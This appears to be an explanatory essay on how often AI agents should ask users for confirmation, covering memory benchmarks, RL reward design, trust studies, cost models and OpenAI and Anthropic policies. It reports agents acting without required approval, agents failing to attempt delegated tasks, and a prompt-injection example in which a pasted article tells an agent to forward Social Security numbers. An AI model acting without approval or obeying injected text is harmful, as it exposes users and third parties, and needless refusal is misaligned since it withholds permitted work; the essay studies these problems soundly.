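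With file memory, the agent recorded User B's request to work on one thing at a time under a general heading, without noting that it concerned personal life. User B later corrected the agent in a work session, and the agent recorded the correction as an exception for closely related items. When the researchers tested the work preference, three of the four models wrongly applied the personal preference, choosing one at a time in all three attempts.

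This happened often. File memory applied one context's preference to the other in 26.9% of the cases where the two differed, compared with 6.0% for agents without memory. That is why file memory was better overall but no better at getting both contexts right. (Its score of 14.4% was lower than the 21.8% without memory, but the difference could be chance.)

An agent that applies a user's preference in the wrong context can do more harm if the preference is to act without asking. Suppose Owen lets his agent message colleagues without asking but wants to approve messages to his mother. If the agent applies the work rule at home, his mother may receive a message he never saw. If it applies the home rule at work, Owen gets requests he doesn't want, but nothing goes out without his approval. An agent could therefore use a permission to act only in the context where the user gave it, and apply a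 request for more checking more widely until the user says otherwise.

### Training a model to ask fewer and better questions

Memory leaves the model unchanged. Another approach is to train the model to consider how much effort its questions require from the user and what that user prefers. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, using simulated users who gave vague instructions and each had one of 20 preferences about questions and answers.

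They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The reward had three parts:

- **The task.** The agent earned up to 1 for a correct result.
- **Question effort.** It earned 0.05 if every question was easy, and lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would need research.
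- **Preference.** It earned 0.05 for respecting the user's preference completely, and lost reward for each violation.

Suppose an agent completes the task perfectly and respects the preference, but asks one question the user can't answer and another that requires the user to read code. Its reward is 1 + 0.05 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.45. An agent that asks neither question and gets the result half right receives at least 0.55, so the training can favour a worse result that bothers the user less.

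The researchers tested versions of a model trained with different parts of the reward. The table gives results for finding the code that needed changing in 488 software problems. The middle column counts a wrong answer to a vague request as a burden if the agent never asked about the request, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

| Training | Accuracy in finding the code | Sessions with low effort for the user | Sessions that respected the preference |
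|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and question effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on the task alone made the agent more accurate but less likely to respect the user's preference. Adding question effort to the training reduced the burden on users but made the agent fit their preferences even less well. An agent trained on the task, question effort and user preferences together was nearly as accurate as one trained on the task alone, and did much better at limiting the burden on users and respecting their preferences.

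LookOut's penalty for a burdensome question, c, depends on the question but not on the user. The agent loses the same amount of reward whether it asks user A or user B, even if B finds the question four times as annoying. Individual differences affect the reward only through its preference part. A natural extension would be to scale the effort penalty to each user.

In the last column, Sun and colleagues also left out sessions in which the agent asked no questions. One of the 20 preferences is for no questions at all, so the average excludes every session in which the agent respected it. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the agent treats someone like Owen once he has given his instructions.

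The results average over 12 preferences used in training and eight that were not, and the researchers report that the training carried over to the new ones. They also tested the agents with real people, who were more satisfied with the trained agents on coding tasks. That is encouraging, but higher average satisfaction doesn't show that each person was asked as often as they wanted.

### How people judge an agent that misjudges them

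Oh and colleagues also used simulated users in their test, Proactivity-Gym, but they included 30 students and professionals too. These participants read about scripted users who had told an agent either to get approval first or to go ahead, imagined being those users, and judged how the agent behaved.

Participants also said whether they would want the agent to propose the action and wait for approval, or to go ahead and report afterwards. The published results don't give the overall split, and it is hard to work out from the other figures. Participants picked the agent that respected the scripted user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons overall, 85.7% when they shared those wishes and 90.6% when they didn't. With 120 comparisons, those figures imply that participants' own wishes differed from the script in 64. But each participant saw two users who required approval and two who didn't. Even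 if all 30 participants had wanted the same thing, they would have differed from the script in 60 cases, so the figure of 64 gives almost no information about how they split.

The answers do show that people can want one thing for themselves and accept that someone else wants another. They also show that people mind an agent skipping required approval more than an agent asking unnecessarily. Some comparisons paired an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval with one that respected those wishes but left out a detail. Participants chose the respectful agent 68.3% of the time when the scripted user had required approval, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead. In the second case, most accepted an unnecessary request in return for better work.

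This suggests that an agent that doesn't yet know its user should start by asking. But the participants only read about the requests, and each story had just a few. Someone who had dealt with 24 requests in a morning might be less forgiving. One participant stopped trusting an agent after it twice asked a user who had told it not to ask.

Trust also depended on the order of events. Participants rated the agent after three events spread over a simulated week. The tasks always turned out correctly, and only the handling of approval varied.

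| What changed between two ratings | Average change in trust (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| The agent respected the user's wishes, then ignored them | −1.86 |
| It ignored them, then respected them | +1.27 |
| It respected them both times | +0.17 |
| It ignored them both times | −0.44 |

When an agent respected the user's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again, average trust fell from 4.43 to 3.43 over the week. Participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71), but they weren't sure the agent would keep it up. An agent that learns from corrections has to make some mistakes first, and MemPABench doesn't measure how much trust users lose from those mistakes. This is another reason to ask users directly on the first day.

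AI judges missed most of this. They gave Claude Opus 5 high marks for trust in the simulated scenarios, including 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable, but it went as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks. This casts some doubt on PrefIx, which also relies on AI judges, although its judges could compare the agent's behaviour with the sequence the user wanted. MemPABench's selection scores don't have this problem, because they only measure whether the agent picked the right setting.

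The agents in Proactivity-Gym also made a different kind of mistake from those in MemPABench, which tended to act without enough checking. When a user had delegated an action, the Proactivity-Gym agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. The difference may arise because the Proactivity-Gym tasks often involved work that nobody had just requested, and models may hesitate more over that. If so, an agent's behavior when it carries out a request is a poor guide to its behavior when it takes the initiative, and designers need to test both.

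When Oh and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from none to the highest level, the quality of its work rose from 50 to 59 out of 100, but the share of tasks in which it went as far as the user wanted rose only from 51% to 54%.

### Where the simulated preferences came from

The preferences in all these tests are invented to some degree. In PrefIx, the researchers wrote them into the simulated users' instructions and gave each preference about the same number of tasks. Sun and colleagues also gave equal weight to each preference they used in training. In Proactivity-Gym, each scenario had one user who wanted to review most actions, one who wanted to delegate and one in between. Equal numbers make the tests fair, but they don't measure how many real people have each preference.

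Li and colleagues derived MemPABench's preferences less directly, basing its four users on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. They used a model to search the scripts of the first three seasons for scenes that showed how each character talked and reacted to other people's help. When a character's speech and reactions suggested different preferences, the reactions took priority. One character gives long speeches but cuts a colleague's explanation short in a meeting, so the corresponding user wants brief answers at work.

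Of the 112 preferences, the researchers confirmed 53 that the model was confident about, kept 34 others after a closer review, and chose the remaining 25 themselves, in some cases because the scripts offered no evidence. They also changed names and places so that an agent couldn't guess preferences by recognizing the character. Agents given the character's identity predicted 53.2% of preferences correctly, and agents given only the disguised profile predicted 46.4%, about the same as chance.

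The four users differed in how much memory helped. The table averages over the four models.

| User | Preferences confirmed with high confidence (of 28) | Right setting, no memory | Right setting, file memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 43.5% | 63.1% |
| B | 16 | 55.4% | 64.9% |
| C | 5 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| D | 5 | 56.9% | 61.3% |

Memory helped most with user A, whose preferences were clearest in the scripts, and least with C and D, whose preferences were hardest to read. Four users are too few to establish a pattern, but strong, obvious preferences would plausibly be easier to learn. Real users may be more like C and D than A, since writers make comic characters consistent and exaggerated.

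Li and colleagues argue that how people want an agent to help them largely follows from how they want other people to help them. This may be true of tone or length, but it is less convincing for approval, because someone may let an experienced colleague send emails unsupervised and still want to read everything an agent writes.

The simulated users are also more forthcoming than real ones. MemPABench requires them to either explicitly accept the agent's behaviour or object to it every time a tested preference comes up. Two people who read a sample of the sessions could identify the preference from these reactions 99.3% of the time. Real users often just click to approve, without saying whether they were glad to be asked. A memory that reaches 59.2% with the simulated users would probably do worse with users who rarely react.

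These tests therefore measure how well agents can follow differences between users, but not how large the differences are. Their size matters when deciding whether learning is worth the trouble. If 90 people in 100 want the self-directed setting at work, an agent that uses it for everyone is right for 90% of them, far better than the best memory in MemPABench managed across all preferences. Most of the answers the permission predictor had to predict were "share", so a fixed rule would have done well there too. If the 100 people instead split evenly among the three settings, using the self-directed setting for everyone would suit only about 33, and a memory that is right 59% of the time would be a large improvement. Researchers could find out which case is closer to the truth by giving simulated users the preferences of real people, in the proportions that a survey finds.

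## Can one check-in policy be right for everyone?

A survey could count how many people hold each preference, but a designer also needs to know whether the differences are worth acting on. If they aren't, an agent could follow one well-chosen check-in policy and skip the learning altogether. The argument that no single policy will do has two premises and a conclusion:

1. With the same task and the same agent, people differ in how much being asked costs them, or in how much a mistake costs them.
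2. The right policy for a person is the one with the lowest expected cost to that person.
3. So no fixed frequency of confirmation requests is right for everyone.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a difference between two people may be too small to change what the agent should do. In the LookOut example, users A and B each lose 20 units when the agent acts wrongly. When it asks a question, A loses 1 unit and B loses 4. If the agent is 97% sure that the user wants an action, the expected loss from acting is 0.6 units, so it should act for both. If it is 60% sure, the expected loss is 8 units, so it should ask both. The agent should treat A and B differently only when the expected loss from acting is between 1 and 4 units. If the agent is right nine times in ten, this happens when a mistake would lose the user between 10 and 40 units.

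The first premise must therefore be that people differ enough to matter on decisions that come up often. This can easily happen with a capable agent. If an agent's confidence is spread evenly between 80% and 100%, for example, it should ask A about three decisions in four and never ask B.

### What a single rule costs

The table gives the expected cost per decision when the agent is 90% sure.

| Rule | User A | User B | Average |
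|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Always act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask A, act for B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Fitting the policy to each person saves 0.5 units per decision compared with the better single rule, so personalization is worthwhile only if learning people's preferences takes less than 0.5 units per decision. Asking "Do you want me to check with you?" once on the first day would take an average of 2.5 units for these two users, which the savings would offset after five decisions.

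The average saving doesn't show who benefits. If the agent previously acted without asking anyone, A gets the whole saving, while B loses 4 units to the first-day question and gains nothing. If it previously asked everyone, B saves 2 units on every decision and A saves nothing. A company deciding whether personalization is worthwhile should therefore start with the people its current default suits worst.

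An agent also loses some of the saving when it guesses wrong about a person. Acting without asking adds 1 unit for A, and asking adds 2 for B, so a wrong guess adds 1.5 units on average. The agent must therefore be right about more than two people in three to do better than always acting. The best memory system in the four-month test with simulated users chose the right setting 59.2% of the time. At that rate the average here would be about 2.1 units, slightly worse than always acting. The comparison is rough, because that test covered many preferences besides approval.

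The saving also depends on how many people resemble each user.

| Share of people like A | Best single rule | Its average cost | Cost of fitting each person | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Act | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | Act | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 67% | Either | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | Ask | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The saving is small when most people are alike, and it shrinks as agents improve. An agent that is 99% confident should act for both A and B without checking in, unless a mistake loses ten times as much, in which case the figures are the same as in the first table.

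### Whether people differ on the same task

The best evidence for the first premise is the survey of 203 developers described earlier, in which the person mattered far more than the type of activity. In a larger survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs on a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent does the task entirely alone, at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't work without continuous human involvement.

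H3 was the dominant choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Workers and AI experts chose the same level for just 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both groups chose at random. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter or so they wanted less.

None of these figures measures how much workers disagree about the same task, because the main results use each task's average or majority vote. The same workers rated how much they wanted an AI system to do each task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), and about 87% of the tasks averaged between 2 and 4. An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3, so one policy would suit them all, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5, so a policy based on the average would suit no one. The number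 of ratings suggests that about seven workers judged each task, which is too few to describe the spread for any one task but enough to estimate it across all 844. The data are public, so a researcher could do this without a new survey.

At least two of the study's 52 experts judged how much human involvement each task needed, and the researchers arranged further reviews where the ratings were far apart. The agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was still only 0.511, which means that the experts disagreed about half as much as chance would produce. They were judging what agents can do, which is a question of fact. Workers probably agree no more closely about what they want, though that is a guess.

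The question's wording is also a problem. Shao and colleagues asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker might choose H5 because they distrust AI, not because they don't mind questions. In the terms used for A and B, the answers mix beliefs about how often the agent is right with the burden of being asked and the harm from mistakes. Of the workers who voiced concerns about AI, 45% mentioned its accuracy or reliability. The researchers collected the answers between January and May 2025, and some workers would presumably answer differently about the agents of late 2026.

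Even when people give different answers, they may be describing different circumstances. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on architecture or security. The same developer could then resemble A in the morning and B in the afternoon. If the burden of a question is 1 unit half the time and 4 units the other half, an agent that fits its requests to the moment saves 0.5 units per decision, the same as when it fits them to the person.

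The conclusion survives this objection, since a fixed check-in frequency would be wrong even for one person. But the objection weakens the case for personal policies. If everyone minds interruptions during security work and nobody minds them after finishing a task, a designer could write one rule about when to interrupt and give it to every user. People may agree more about timing than about approval. In the scenario study by Oh and colleagues, participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it if the agent worked overnight, even when the result needed correcting.

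The developer survey is the main evidence that circumstances alone don't explain how much confirmation people want, but all 11 activities it covered were software work. If it had asked about both renaming a file and wiring money, differences between situations would surely have mattered more, as they did in the study of data sharing.

Some differences are hard to assign to either the person or their circumstances. Ruth would lose a client if the agent sent a clumsy email, while Owen's colleagues would shrug it off. We could call that a difference in circumstances, since anyone with Ruth's clients would lose as much. But the agent can't tell this from the task, which is "move a meeting" in both cases, and it applies to nearly everything Ruth does, so the agent has to learn it about her.

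### What people want and what would cost them least

According to the second premise, the right policy for a person is the one that leaves them best off. This may differ from the policy they want, which will not always protect them. That is a reason not to simply copy each person's stated preference into the agent, but it doesn't undermine the premise itself.

Suppose a user weighs errors and questions as A does. They judge correctly how annoying questions are, but believe the agent is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. They expect to lose 0.2 units by letting the agent act and 1 unit by answering a question, so they turn confirmation off. The real expected loss from acting is 2 units, so they lose an extra unit per decision on average.

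A designer can therefore split the estimates between the user and the company. Only the user knows how burdensome a question is, so the agent should take their word for it. The company knows better how often the agent fails, and should give users that figure so they don't have to guess. Estimating the loss from a mistake takes both, because the company may know that a deleted folder is unrecoverable while only the user knows what was in it. If a user with accurate information still wants fewer confirmation requests than the calculation supports, the disagreement is about values, and the user has a strong claim to decide when nobody else will be harmed.

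The premise also seems to be that every question is a burden, though some people are glad to be asked. LookOut's threshold for acting is 1 − c/L, where c is the burden of a question and L is the loss from a wrong action. If being asked is worth half a unit to the user (c = −0.5) and a wrong action loses 20, the threshold is 1.025. No agent can be more than 100% sure, so it should keep asking however reliable it becomes. Ruth may be glad to be asked, since reading each email before it goes out is part of how she looks after her clients.

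A more serious difficulty is that each decision affects later ones. A needless request today makes the user a little less likely to read tomorrow's, and one unwelcome action can make them doubt a long run of good ones. A policy that minimizes the expected cost of each decision separately may therefore not minimize the total over a year. The premise still holds if "expected cost" covers the whole period, but the calculation becomes much harder, and nobody has measured how quickly needless requests reduce a particular person's attention.

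The same problem affects learning, because an agent may take a tired user's quick approvals for a preference. The risk grows with the stakes. Say the agent can't tell whether it is dealing with a real B, for whom a question costs 4 units, or a tired A, for whom it costs 1. Let w be the probability that the user is a real B. Asking then costs 1 + 3w on average. With the agent right 90% of the time:

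| Loss from a wrong action | Expected loss from acting | How sure the agent must be before it stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | w above 33% |
| 35 | 3.5 | w above 83% |
| 1,000 | 100 | never |

Quick clicks may be enough evidence for an agent to stop asking about calendar entries, but not about bank transfers. The table is based on the assumption that A would read any further requests. If A is too tired to read them, the agent gains little by asking, and it should postpone dangerous actions until A has rested or not take them at all.

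### One rule that takes the user as an input

A critic could object that one check-in policy can be right for everyone, since the formula from Bui and Evangelopoulos is a single policy that takes the individual developer as an input.

The critic is right about the formula. A universal policy always exists in the sense that any collection of personal policies can be rewritten as one policy that looks up who the user is. The argument rules out only policies that ignore the user. A and B could share the instruction "ask whenever the expected loss from acting exceeds the burden of a question on this person", and one of them would still be asked far more often than the other.

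The dispute then becomes a practical one, because a universal formula helps only if the agent can fill in the user's term easily and correctly. There may also be more than one personal term. Oh and colleagues score an agent's design by adding up the quality of its work, its timing and the user's trust, each weighted by importance. They don't make the weights personal, but Ruth would presumably give more weight to trust and Owen more to the finished work. The agent would have to find out each additional personal term.

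### What OpenAI and Anthropic fix

AI companies have already had to choose a rule, because their agents serve millions of people they don't know. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, has a section on agents. OpenAI added its principle for agents in September 2025, comparing the agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

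OpenAI requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, called a scope of autonomy. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The agent may not go outside the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI gives these requirements its highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override them. The user and agent can still agree on what the scope contains, including how many times the agent pauses.

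In one of OpenAI's examples, a programmer has set code changes to apply automatically, and the agent fixes a memory leak without asking anything. In another, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to "go ahead and book everything". The recommended reply still stops once to confirm the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline. Owen would get a request he had tried to avoid, and Ruth would probably still want to check the flights.

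OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, since they could start confirming everything out of habit. For unclear requests, it tells its models to assume that a user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person, and so to avoid trivial clarifying questions. If the user's preferred trade-off remains unclear, the agent should make assumptions acceptable across the plausible cases. For A and B, this means limiting the larger of their losses rather than the average. If the agent always asks, one of them loses 4 units, but if it always acts, neither loses more than 2, so it should act. If a mistake lost 100 units instead of 20, each would lose 10 units if the agent acted and at most 4 if it asked, so it should ask.

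In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules. They reserve firm rules for certain cases, such as when errors would be severe. They want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and also give weight to their long-term wellbeing. They don't consider too much caution automatically safe, because being unhelpful also has downsides.

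Businesses that build products on Claude can change its default behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can adjust it further within the limits the business allows. A business can also stop users from changing some settings, for reasons that may be unrelated to what those users want.

| | What the company fixes | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An agreed scope with a time limit, no action outside it, and as few irreversible effects as possible | Goals, budget, tools and when the agent pauses |
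| Askell and Carlsmith | An order of priorities, with safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness, and limits on what businesses may alter | Default behaviour, as far as the business allows |

Both companies fix some limits and a way of reaching agreement, but neither sets how often an agent should check in, so the number of confirmation requests varies with the user and the task. This is the kind of universal rule the critic had in mind, and it is consistent with the argument.

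OpenAI has since moved further towards inferring what users want. In March 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* described agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. In October 2026, the company rewrote the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

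An agent that draws on memories could spare Owen many requests. It could also mistake what he wanted during a tired week for a lasting preference, or apply a habit from work to family life, as agents with file memory often did in tests. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be more careful about instructions that loosen its default behaviour than about instructions that tighten it. A designer could apply the same principle to inferred preferences, so that an agent asks more often after one complaint but asks less often only when explicitly told to.

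### Harm to other people and mandatory confirmation

The problems described so far affect only the user. The second premise leaves out harm to other people, such as the colleagues who waited while Friday kept postponing a meeting.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure about an action, and a mistake would lose user B 20 units and other people 30. B's own expected loss from the action is 2 units, less than the 4 units B loses by being asked, so B prefers the agent to act. Counting everyone, the expected loss is 5 units, so the agent should ask. A would want to be asked anyway. Once the total loss from a mistake passes 40 units, the best policy for both users is to ask, however well the agent has learned their preferences.

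The main argument for mandatory confirmation is that some actions have an expected harm large enough to outweigh even the strongest dislike of being asked, so asking is right for everyone. Asking is wrong for everyone when the expected harm is too small to outweigh even the mildest dislike. Individual differences matter only for the decisions in between, so a designer could fix the policy at both extremes and personalize the middle. A permission system does roughly this when it never asks about reading files and always asks about releasing software.

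Attackers provide another argument. OpenAI wants its models to lean towards asking before any potentially costly action in three situations:

- An instruction doesn't fit what the user otherwise seems to want.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not".
- It is unclear where an instruction came from.

In one example, a user pastes an article about productivity into a request for an email summary. The article's last line tells the agent to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The agent should write the summary and ask whether the user meant the rest. Owen's general wish not to be asked doesn't apply here, because the request for the search may not be his. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar reason for having firm rules, which is that a model without them is easier to manipulate.

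Mandatory requests protect people only if the user reads them. In the example with user B, if users catch 59.6% of unwanted actions, as the people in Yan's experiment did, a mandatory request is worth B's 4 units only when the total loss from a mistake exceeds about 67 units. If they catch 5%, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, the loss has to exceed 800 units, and at that level the agent should refuse the action instead of asking. People read less carefully as requests pile up, so the list of mandatory ones should be short.

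Companies will be tempted to require many confirmations, since each request shifts some of the blame to whoever clicked "approve". A user's approval also doesn't mean that the people who would be harmed have consented. If an agent is about to send a client's papers to the wrong firm, a confirmation request protects the client only if the user reads it carefully. An automatic check that blocks the message would protect the client even if the user was tired.
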